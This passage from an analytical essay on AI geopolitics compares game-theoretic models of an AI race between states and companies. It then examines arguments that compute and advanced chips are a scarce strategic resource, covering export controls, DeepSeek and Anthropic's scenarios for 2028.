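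A close race is very dangerous when every team knows everyone's capability, a result that surprised people. Suppose the leader has safety level *s* and is ahead by a gap *d*. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to *s* − *d*, which is then its chance of success. If it accepts defeat, it can expect a payoff of *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = *d*/*e*, so the leader cuts its safety to that level, at which the second team no longer gains by undercutting it. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

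Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, have less reason to cut corners. A small cut in safety only slightly raises the chance of winning, and it makes disaster more likely if the team does win. Between these cases, a team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
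|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. When no team knows any team's capability, each of five equal teams expects to win only one time in five, so it seldom bears the consequences of its own recklessness. More teams can make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to come first. The safety ranking of the information cases also varies. When skill matters little (low µ) and enmity is low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

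### When knowing the rival's progress helps

The teams in this model choose once and can't respond to what they see, so they can use information only to judge how much safety they must give up to win. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two players change speed at any moment, while a safety threshold (the state of safety research, for instance) rises at a steady rate. The further the leading AI is above the threshold, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both players' profits. The players are companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

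In this game, secrecy makes restraint harder. A player that can hide its progress for some time can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes breaking a pause more attractive. This is compatible with the result of Armstrong and colleagues, because the two models concern different uses of information. In their model the race is already on, and learning that a rival is close behind gives a player a reason to hurry. Here, seeing quickly that a rival has broken a pause lets a player respond, and the prospect of a response discourages cheating. An inspection that reveals both a rival's progress and whether it has broken a pause could therefore either speed up a race or discourage cheating.

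### Roussel and colleagues' four worlds

Armstrong and colleagues never let a disaster be worse than defeat by a hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, remove that limit and replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between pausing and racing. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, so it is worth checking how much the result depends on their numbers. The model has five quantities:

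- The capability gap Δ (delta) is the leader's advantage in computing power, research progress and economic size. Zero means parity.
- The winner's advantage *W* runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*.
- The cost of lost control, *C*, falls on both states. It uses the same scale as a safe win and can be far above 1.
- Uncertainty σ (sigma) describes how little anyone knows about whether and how superintelligence can be built. When it is small, a slight lead nearly decides the race.
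- Safety *s* is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A racing winner therefore loses control with a probability of 15%, a figure the authors base on surveys of AI researchers.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ))

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718. Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the racer's odds of winning by *e*^((1−*s*)/σ). With σ at 0.1 that factor is about 4.5, which turns an even contest into an 82% chance. A state's expected payoff is then

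*P*(win) × [*s*ᵢ − (1 − *s*ᵢ)*C*] + *P*(lose) × [*s*ⱼ(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*ⱼ)*C*]

where *s*ᵢ is its own safety level and *s*ⱼ its rival's.

Take two equal states in a winner-takes-all race, with Δ = 0, *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. One state's payoffs are:

| What happens | Payoff | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.695 − 0.123*C* | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
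| It pauses alone | 0.182 − 0.123*C* | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15*C* | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

If the rival pauses, racing raises the state's chance of a safe win from 50% to 69.5% and the chance of catastrophe from zero to 12.3%. The 19.5-point gain outweighs the 12.3-point risk only if *C* is below 1.59, so above that value the state's best response is to pause too.

If the rival races, pausing lowers the state's chance of a safe win much more, from 42.5% to 18.2%. It lowers the chance of catastrophe less, from 15% to 12.3%, because the reckless rival usually wins. Pausing is the better choice only if *C* exceeds 8.86.

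These best responses produce the four worlds. In preemption, the only equilibrium is for both to race, as at *C* = 1, where the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. In the trust world, both racing and both pausing are equilibria, as at *C* = 5. In safe harmony, the only equilibrium is for both to pause, as at *C* = 10. Subversion needs a gap between the states: the leader is so likely to win, and so worried about catastrophe, that it pauses even if its rival races, and the laggard takes the opportunity to race. The authors' thresholds, with *W* and σ unchanged, put the boundaries at these values of *C*:

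| Gap Δ | Leader's chance if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | none | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 73% | below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | none | above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | 88% | below 1.35 | none | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |

When one state has a small lead, the laggard needs a stronger fear of catastrophe to join a pause than it would if the two were level. With a bigger lead, the danger is that the leader pauses and the laggard does not. At Δ = 0.2, a laggard that races against a pausing leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

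The thresholds change considerably with the other inputs. At parity, cutting *W* to 0.7 lowers them from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to 0.76 and 2.16, since racing gives less advantage when luck matters more. If racing carries a 5% risk of lost control instead of 15%, the first threshold rises to 2.93 and the second falls to 5.16. The second falls because the model ties speed to danger, so a state that takes less risk also gains less speed.

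Roussel and colleagues pay too little attention to what "pause" means. Two states that pause in this model still share the prize, because one of them eventually wins in complete safety, so pausing together is worth 0.5. If a moratorium meant that nobody got superintelligence, and both states valued that at 0, a state would prefer the moratorium to racing alone only if *C* were above 5.67. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising, and cite opinion polls, experts' open letters and the new AI safety institutes. These are evidence of concern, but they don't show that either government puts *C* anywhere near a threshold.

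### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman reach the trust dilemma without estimating how much harm losing control would do. They argue that the assumptions behind an American crash programme to build superintelligence undermine the case for it. Advocates assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, know this and care most about survival. If so, a rival has reason to attack the programme before it succeeds. A system able to overpower a great military could also destroy the state that built it if control failed, and the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions. A state would have to get past all of these dangers to win, so one that cares about survival should prefer that nobody races.

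The paper's example shows why a state might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, while holding back carries a 20% chance that China builds it. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as lost control, they will build. The argument for restraint therefore requires an agreement that makes China less likely to build superintelligence, as well as fear of the technology.

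The trust a state needs before it pauses also depends on the payoff for being deceived. Katzke and Futerman set this payoff at 0, only slightly below the 1 that each state gets when both race, which is reasonable if a race is nearly as bad as subjugation. If it were −20 and the other payoffs stayed the same, a state would need to be 72% sure that its rival will pause too, instead of 11%, and their claim that verification could be "far from perfect" would no longer hold.

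They are optimistic about verification because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. They concede that this could change if developers learn to train across many sites or with much less computing power. A more immediate difficulty is that developers also use huge data centres to serve customers, so finding one doesn't show what it is for.

### Premature deployment when everyone shares the ruin

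Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion using real options, a branch of finance that treats an investment as a right to act now or wait. A greater risk of failure normally makes waiting more attractive. Tan argues that it does not when the loser of the race also suffers from the winner's failure.

Let *V* be the value of AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, π (pi) the probability that it is safe and *D* the damage to each player if it isn't. If the follower gets a share *S* of the prize, the payoffs are

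Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected damage, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better when *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π), which rises with *D*. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where players deploy although they expect to lose by it. With *I* = 1, π = 0.8, *D* = 20 and no prize for the follower, the region runs from 1.25 to 6.25. If *D* is 100, the upper limit rises to 26.25.

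Mutual distrust increases the incentive to deploy. Suppose a player thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 60%. With *D* at 20, preventing the rival from going first is worth 4 units, which is more than the cost of deployment. The player would then deploy even a system with no economic value, purely to protect the world from its rival's.

Tan's preferred remedy for a winner-takes-all race is to share the prize. If the follower gets half, neither side gains by going first. In the example above, a share of 44% is enough to delay deployment until it benefits the two players jointly. The remedy is limited because a state that had won complete dominance could refuse to share it. Tan also expects inspections to ease a race while both sides are far from AGI, but to intensify it when the state that is behind sees that its rival is nearly there.

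*D* cancels because Tan defines waiting as holding back while the leader deploys, so the follower's caution does not prevent the damage. If both could wait, *D* would not cancel, because neither would face the damage until one of them deployed. Tan accepts this difference from Abraham and colleagues and says that their model describes the choice before a race starts, while his describes a race already under way. The RAND model has the same cancellation when the rival accelerates.

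Much of the disagreement between the models therefore comes down to whether one state's restraint makes the world safer:

| Model | Does restraint by one state reduce the shared danger? | Stable result if catastrophe is very costly |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | No, if the rival accelerates | Both hold back, or both accelerate |
| Tan | No, because the rival deploys instead | Early deployment |
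| Roussel and colleagues | Yes, because the careful state may win | Both pause |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes, if the state that pauses is ahead | Both keep pace with safety |

For the United States, which leads, restraint might well buy some safety. For China it would buy less while American developers carried on.

### Relaxing the assumptions

All these models treat each player as a single decision-maker with consistent aims, but real governments change, and a president who faces an election within four years may give little weight to a catastrophe that might come in ten. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, this has the same effect as lowering *C*, which shrinks the range in which a pause is stable. It doesn't change the prisoner's dilemma, since short-sighted leaders have even less reason to hold back. Companies also do most of the AI development, and their race has its own incentives.

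People may not weigh risks as the models assume, either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round a player could move 1 step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely, and unsafe moves added to that player's own chance of a setback. Raising the maximum chance from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often players moved unsafely. They were more likely to do so after their opponent had and, less clearly, when they had fallen behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and the risk in the game was private, not shared. Still, the experiment casts doubt on the idea that a high enough *C* alone will make states pause, and it fits the trust dilemma, in which players respond to what they expect of each other.

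Adding players weakens the trust dilemma most. With the payoffs from *The Manhattan Trap*, a state facing a single rival needs to be 11% sure that the rival will keep the agreement. If it faces four rivals, and one cheat is enough to break the agreement, it must be 58% sure of each. Armstrong and colleagues similarly found that more teams usually mean more danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result about companies, that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. Tan's cancellation still holds for any number of players, because all of them suffer the same ruin.

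The case for an unavoidable race depends more on the assumption that the winner gains a large advantage than on any other. Many scholars doubt that assumption, and the advantage is small if the loser can build its own superintelligence soon afterwards. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, with the states at parity and σ at 0.1, a state would answer a pause with a pause once *W* falls below about 0.39, even if *C* were zero. Tan's suicide region also disappears as the follower's share approaches half.

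States can also reward and punish each other when no single round is decisive. Abraham and colleagues let their game repeat until AGI arrives, with some return on AI investment in every round. Suppose the gain from accelerating alone exceeds the shared cost by 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds if the slower pace earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the slower pace must earn at least 1 more. Agreement therefore gets harder as AGI comes closer. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyzes a sequence of such games and finds that shared risks that accumulate could make cooperation possible.

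Even a verified pause may have a time limit. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so after two years a secret dash would take only 5.7 months. Deterring a dash therefore requires ever closer monitoring, which after about 19 months costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out the pause from the start. Gan took some of the inputs from a scenario and assumed others, so the dates are only illustrative. The more robust finding is that a pause becomes easier to break if it freezes AI capability but lets computing power grow.

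The results also depend on the payoffs, which the modellers choose. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a 10% chance of catastrophe could be enough to keep two states in an agreement. This assumes that they value winning at about 1.5 times the existing balance of power and that whoever cheats first has at most a 75% chance of winning. A simple version of the calculation, in which defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, gives a threshold of 11%. If the states value winning at three times the existing balance, the threshold rises to 56%. A smaller prize for winning and a greater fear of catastrophe both favour restraint in every model here except Tan's, where fear of catastrophe has no effect, so the direction of these effects is fairly secure. The exact thresholds are uncertain, and nobody has measured what either government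 thinks winning is worth.

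## The case that compute is a scarce strategic resource

People who treat compute as a strategic resource think the game models leave out the main difficulty, which is that a state may decide to race but lack the chips to do so. Training a frontier model requires chips, so a country that depends on a rival for them can go only as fast as the rival allows, however much it wants to win. The argument draws on older thinking about oil, explosives and trade embargoes.

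### What makes an asset strategic

Governments use the word "strategic" for almost anything they care about. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a stricter definition:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. Freight transport does more for growth than high fashion, so it scores higher.

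An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. For instance, a company that buys a cheap part from abroad doesn't bear all the harm to its country if a war cuts off the supply. Where externalities are large, companies and branches of the military will make choices that are bad for the country unless the government intervenes.

Nationalization (unrelated to state ownership here) is how much more the externality helps or harms one country than its rivals. Basic medical research scores low on this measure. Companies invest too little in it because they can't capture all its benefits, but those benefits spread to every country.

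Because the formula multiplies the factors, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. The M240 machine gun is essential to infantry, but most countries can easily make or buy such guns, so no government needs a strategy for them. ITER, a 35-nation fusion project, would be extremely hard to duplicate, but its results will go to many countries. Even nuclear weapons may score low, because states already give them all the attention they need.

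Ding and Dafoe describe three "logics" by which an asset can produce the kind of externality that makes it strategic. The cumulative logic applies when an early lead makes it hard for rivals to catch up. Their example is aircraft engines, where research is so expensive and experience matters so much that Chinese defence firms still lag behind the leading producers despite government support.

The infrastructure logic applies to technologies whose benefits spread far beyond the firms that sell them. Between 1850 and 1890, American railroads let workers move, factories grow and food reach distant markets, but the railroad companies earned only part of the value they created. Militaries can also miss such benefits. The German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s but shared nothing with the air force. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected a British bombing raid, but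 nobody sent up fighters.

The dependency logic applies when an essential good has few suppliers and few substitutes, so that an enemy could cut it off. In the First World War, Germany needed nitrates for explosives, Chile produced almost 80% of the world's supply, and the British navy stopped the shipments. But German industry had learned to make synthetic nitrogen. Without it, Germany might have lost the war much earlier. A blockade loses its force once the other side finds a substitute, and the main long-term worry about chip controls is that the same will happen to them.

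A state's desire for the best technology can conflict with its need for a secure supply. Before the First World War, Churchill had to decide whether to convert the British navy from coal to oil. Oil made ships faster and gave them a longer range, but Britain had plenty of coal and would have to import oil from distant countries. Chinese officials face a similar choice about Nvidia's chips, which are better than Huawei's but which Washington can cut off.

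### The rivalry with Japan as a test

Ding and Dafoe applied their theory to the American rivalry with Japan in the 1980s and 1990s, when government agencies, academics and industry associations published dozens of lists of critical technologies. They looked for assets that American officials wrongly treated as strategic and for strategic assets that officials missed.

In 1986 the United States mistakenly designated the whole machine tool industry as strategic and negotiated five-year limits on exports from Japan and other countries. Many machine tools were standard products, and new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain were already making the United States less dependent on Japan. The limits held these suppliers back. A better policy would have concentrated on a few specialised products, such as grinders for ceramics, where Japan dominated American imports.

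The Pentagon overlooked the strategic importance of a rayon fibre because it judged technologies by how much they improved its weapons. In November 1988 Avtex, an American clothing-materials company, announced that it was closing because of foreign competition. It turned out to be the only producer of the fibre, which missile and rocket makers needed, and certifying another source would have taken longer than the remaining supply would last. Officials eventually negotiated a deal to keep Avtex open.

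This is a fairly easy test of Ding and Dafoe's theory because they applied it in hindsight, and they say the case illustrates the theory without proving it. Japan's later economic troubles removed the danger in machine tools anyway. Still, the case is a good warning against broad labels. "Semiconductors" is as loose a category as "machine tools" was, and it covers both the chip in a washing machine and the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei can't get enough of.

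### Chips, models and electricity in the formula

For AI, Ding and Dafoe consider the infrastructure logic the most important. They compare AI to electricity, which transformed manufacturing only after complementary inventions such as the steam turbine, and they expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy. They also think analysts pay too much attention to dependency. They wrote before ChatGPT, and developers' need for compute has grown enormously since. The dependency logic therefore deserves more weight than it did in 2021, though the infrastructure logic is no weaker.

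The inputs and products of AI are rated quite differently. Ding and Dafoe find that chips have fitted all three logics, and they list electricity as strategic from 1890 to 1920. The other ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Asset | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Strategic level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | High | High, under all three logics | High, but lower if foreigners can rent them | High |
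| Frontier models that a company keeps private | High | High, through wide benefits and perhaps a lasting head start | Medium, because rivals can steal or distil them | Medium to high |
| Open-weight models | High | High, through wide benefits | Low, because anyone can download them | Low |
| Electricity | High | Medium, through benefits to many industries | High, because most power stays in the country that generates it | Medium |

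Chips rate highly on every factor that makes a resource strategic. Only a few firms can make advanced ones, a wide range of industries uses them, and a chip in use by one user can't serve another at the same time.

Open-weight models score low on this formula, although they may be extremely useful. When a Chinese company releases one, American firms can use it the next day, so the release does little to strengthen China against the United States. It may win China customers and influence, but the formula would have to count those as a separate asset. A private model's strategic value depends on how long its owner can keep rivals from copying it.

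Electricity is essential to AI, but neither the United States nor China can switch off the other's supply, so the dependency logic hardly applies. Each country has to solve its own shortage, and China is ahead. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), Senate testimony by Anthropic's head of national security, reports that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. China keeps 80% to 100% more capacity than it needs, while American regional grids typically keep about 15% more. According to the testimony, compute, energy and talent are three critical resources, and China meaningfully lags only in compute.

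The formula has no units, so two people who disagree about a score cannot settle it by measurement. The formula works better as a checklist. Someone who calls an asset strategic has to explain what private buyers and sellers are getting wrong, and why the benefit or harm would fall on one country more than another.

### Dependence as power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how trade produces political power. Both sides gain from trade, so either can threaten to stop it. The threat is stronger if the other side gains a lot from the trade and would find switching partners slow and painful.

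A threat to cut off a country's foreign chips is stronger the longer the country would take to replace them. If it would lose 10 units a year without them, its total loss would be 5 units if finding a replacement took six months and 100 if it took ten years. The supplier would also lose sales, so it has to be able to bear the loss more easily than the buyer can. The United States is in a strong position by this measure, because American developers want more chips than the industry can make and would probably buy many of those that China did not get.

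Power can also come from being a large customer. Hirschman's main case was Germany in the 1930s, which bought so much from the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe that they could not easily find other markets. A country that depends on others in one trade can also dominate another. Chhabra complains that China grants licences for rare earths and magnets and seeks advanced American technology in return.

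Decades later, in *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman criticised his earlier work for stopping at the imbalance in dependence between countries. A dependent country usually cares more about its dependence than the dominant country does, so it may work harder to escape than the dominant country works to stop it. If this holds for chips, a supplier's power declines as the supplier uses it.

Hirschman mostly studied pairs of countries, whereas Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, study whole networks. Newcomers tend to join the network that already has the most members, and large producers have lower costs, so money, data and goods come to flow through a few hubs. Companies build these hubs to save money, and governments later discover that they can use them for coercion. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon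 effect, or cut others off, the chokepoint effect.

Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The legal-affairs site Lawfare recounts that the United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001, and that in 2012 the United States and Europe had Iranian banks cut off from the system. The United States could not have cut them off alone, because SWIFT is based near Brussels.

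A state needs legal or physical authority over a hub to use it in this way, as well as domestic laws and agencies suited to the purpose. The United States can collect information through its authority over the internet's hubs, but Farrell and Newman found that it had no institutions for ordering companies to cut another country off.

Both conditions help to explain the chip controls. Washington has legal authority over Nvidia but had to persuade the Dutch government to restrict ASML. Rented chips are more like the internet, because American companies own much of the world's cloud capacity but the United States has no legal means to close this hub, since export law doesn't cover remote access. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes as the most comprehensive American attempt to use dominance in chips and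 cloud services to regulate compute worldwide. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025.

The Chip Security Act, which was before Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

### How far chips resemble oil

Chips are often compared to oil. Campanella and Haigh (2025) write that chips, and the data they support, "will be the oil of the future". Russell and McGravey (2025), in *Digital oil*, develop the comparison at length and prefer it to the more common one with nuclear weapons. Private companies dominate both oil and chips, governments compete over them, and their supply chains are easy to disrupt. Oil also fits all three of Ding and Dafoe's logics. In 2024 China spent over $400 billion on imported semiconductors, more than on any other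 import, including oil, though that figure covers every kind of chip.

But the differences affect how an embargo would work:

| | Oil | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Deposits that a country has or lacks | Factories and know-how that a country can try to acquire |
| Suppliers | Many countries | One or a few firms at several stages |
| Effect of use | Destroys the oil | Leaves the chip working for years |
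| Effect of storage | Little loss of value | Rapid loss of value as better chips appear |
| Place of use | Wherever the engine or power station is | Any data centre with a good connection |

A chip embargo takes effect more slowly than an oil embargo. Oil is used up, so engines stop when the reserves run out. In 1941 the United States supplied about 80% of Japan's oil, and its embargo had devastating effects on the Japanese forces. Chips already in a country keep running after an embargo begins, so the target falls behind only gradually, as other countries install more and better chips. This takes years, which the target can use to build its own chip factories.

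Hoarding chips doesn't help the target much, either. Oil is hard to stockpile because countries burn so much of it, but stored oil stays useful, while stored chips become outdated. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years while costs halved. At that rate, a country could match the computing power of a four-year-old stockpile with new chips for a quarter of the original price, and that of a six-year-old stockpile for an eighth.

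Remote access makes chips both harder and easier to control than oil. Oil has to be delivered before it can be used, but a Chinese company can train a model on chips that stay in Malaysia. However, the owner of a data centre can cut off a remote customer at any moment, while a supplier can't take back oil it has delivered.

The supply of chips is also more concentrated than the supply of oil. Only ASML makes EUV machines, so a chipmaker cut off from it has no other source, whereas an oil importer can often replace a lost supplier. Farrell and Newman exclude from their theory commodities that have many suppliers and need no network, which would seem to cover a good part of the oil trade.

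The comparison is not by itself an argument for an embargo. Russell and McGravey recommend international regulatory bodies and policies to keep markets stable, which is closer to how oil importers try to protect their supplies than to an attempt to cut off a rival's.

### Why compute is easier to control than other inputs

People who write about AI policy paid little attention to chips at first. Foreign Affairs' *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* was an early complaint about this, and called cutting-edge compute "a powerful point of leverage between nations". The fullest explanation of why comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They rate compute, the other inputs and the finished model on four properties:

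| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Easy to deny to others | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Easy to measure | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is easy to detect because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, housed in buildings that need a lot of power and cooling and can be as large as several football fields. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. Compute is also easy to deny to others, because whoever has the chip can unplug it. Officials can count chips and look up their speed. The supply can't expand quickly, since the EUV lithography machines used to make advanced chips took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

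A government can do little to contain an algorithm once it is published. American officials tried to restrict RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s and failed. Talent is hard to measure, and free countries have good reasons not to control where people work or what they think. Trained models come from few developers, but a single copy can run on relatively little compute and spread to many users.

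These ratings only compare compute with the alternatives, and compute can still be hard to control. Sastry and colleagues note that a government could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Better algorithms weaken any limit on chips, and some small, specialised models may be dangerous. Controls also give their targets a reason to evade them or build a separate supply chain.

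Compute is harder to count than the table suggests. In December 2025 Chhabra said that the best American-designed AI chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that production was probably roughly 100 times larger. Together, those figures would put American output at about 400 times China's. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 put Nvidia's output at roughly 28 times Huawei's. The two estimates cover different years and companies, but a gap that wide shows how little outsiders know about Chinese production.

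Sastry and colleagues focus mainly on preventing reckless or malicious uses of AI, and one of their ideas is a joint international project. The properties of compute that let a government deny chips to a rival would also help two rivals verify an agreement. A state can't easily embargo a rival and verify an agreement with it at the same time, because a country that expects an embargo will want to hide its chips.

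### Amodei on DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek nearly matched the performance of leading American models at an apparently much lower cost. Many people concluded that US export controls on AI chips had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei (2025) argued instead that DeepSeek's result made the controls more important.

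Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling by a factor of about four each year, so a company copying a year-old American model should expect to pay about a quarter of the original price. DeepSeek's V3 was also weaker than those American models, and a model of its quality should have needed about half the compute. V3 would therefore have been on trend even if it had cost only an eighth as much to train.

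When a company halves the cost of training a model, it usually spends the same money on training a better one, because better models are worth so much. Cheaper training therefore need not reduce the number of chips that companies buy. DeepSeek itself reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei put that number within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had.

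Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. American companies would have both. If China did too, the world would be "bipolar", and Amodei feared that China might then pull ahead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. If China did not, the world would be "unipolar" for a time, with only the United States and its allies holding such systems. That temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI can help to build better AI. This assumes a high φ in the toy equation for AI progress.

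The essay argues that smuggling would not close the gap because smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but $10 billion is hard to hide and $100 billion harder still. This argument looks weaker now than it did in early 2025, given Epoch AI's estimate that about a third of China's compute was smuggled. The essay also does not discuss chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Stealing a finished model would only partly defeat the controls, because the thief would avoid the cost of training but would still need a great many chips to run the model on a large scale.

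404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objected to Amodei's choice between a world dominated by American AI and one dominated by Chinese AI. The objection is partly unfair, since Amodei also describes a bipolar world with two powers. But he does not consider that such a world might stay balanced for long, and he gives only a brief argument for expecting China to win.

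### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Amodei's company, Anthropic, published a longer version of the case in *2028* (May 2026). The paper calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI and describes two ways the next two years could go.

In the first scenario, the United States tightens its controls, hinders distillation and promotes American AI at home and abroad. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI and strengthen their computer security. In the second scenario, Washington loosens the controls or leaves their gaps open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains more from them because its companies and government adopt them faster. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres around the world, using older chips that China can spare because it has American chips at home.

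The paper's main difficulty is explaining why Chinese models are already so close to American ones if China is so short of compute. Anthropic answers that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers, smuggle American chips or rent them in places such as Southeast Asia, and distil American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It argues that the American lead would grow if the United States stopped both this access to chips and the distillation. It cites a study which found that stronger restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Epoch AI's figures imply a ratio of about seven for the compute added since 2022.

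Anthropic also answers the argument that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more inventive. Finding more efficient algorithms takes experiments that use compute, so a chip shortage slows that search. Beijing's large chip programmes also began years before the export controls, so the controls can't have prompted them. Neither point rules out that the controls made China try harder.

According to the paper, a large lead would also make AI safer, because companies in a close race feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. This claim agrees with the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes fewer risks when it is further ahead. It fits less well with the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which a large gap can tempt the weaker state to race while the leader pauses. Anthropic expects a large American lead to make China more willing to cooperate on safety, but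 gives little evidence for this.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies. It sells models that compete with Chinese ones, and it would benefit from rules against distillation, government help in selling American AI abroad and fewer rivals for scarce chips. It has also turned away business. In September 2025 it barred companies majority-owned by firms from China and other restricted regions, wherever they operate, which Chhabra presented as putting national security first. Nvidia has the opposite commercial interest, since it wants to sell to China. In the same Senate testimony, Chhabra urged the government not to allow sales of chips as powerful as the H200. The Trump administration rejected that advice in the month of the testimony.

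### What the scarcity view predicts

The main prediction is that the gap in AI capability will follow the gap in compute, after a delay while developers install new chips and train models on them. Looser controls should therefore help Chinese developers catch up, and tighter ones should set them back.

Controls should also stay effective longest at the stages with the fewest suppliers and the skills that are hardest to copy. A ban on EUV machines should outlast a ban on finished chips, which can be smuggled, and both should outlast any attempt to keep models secret. Countries that control a chokepoint should gain bargaining power even if they build no frontier models, while countries without one should compete to host data centres or sign supply agreements. These predictions don't depend on an arms race, because a country short of chips would look for more even if it had no enemy, just as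 oil importers build reserves against storms and strikes as well as wars.

The prediction about capability is difficult to test, because Anthropic can credit the controls if Chinese models fall behind and blame gaps in the controls if they keep up. The best test would be a year or two in which smuggling, foreign rental and distillation all fell sharply. If Chinese developers still stayed within a few months of the frontier, compute would matter much less than Amodei thinks.

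## The case that AI competition is not a race

Arms-race theorists and people who treat compute as a strategic resource disagree about what drives AI competition, but most of them assume that it matters greatly which country builds the most capable AI first. Some scholars doubt this. Scharre's objection to the term "arms race" might no longer apply if military spending on AI rose sharply, but these scholars' objections still would. Some of them argue that countries gain lasting power by using a technology widely, whoever invented it. Others argue that a lead in AI soon disappears, or that a nuclear-armed rival could survive it. Still others argue that talk of a race is helping to create one.

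### Ding's diffusion theory

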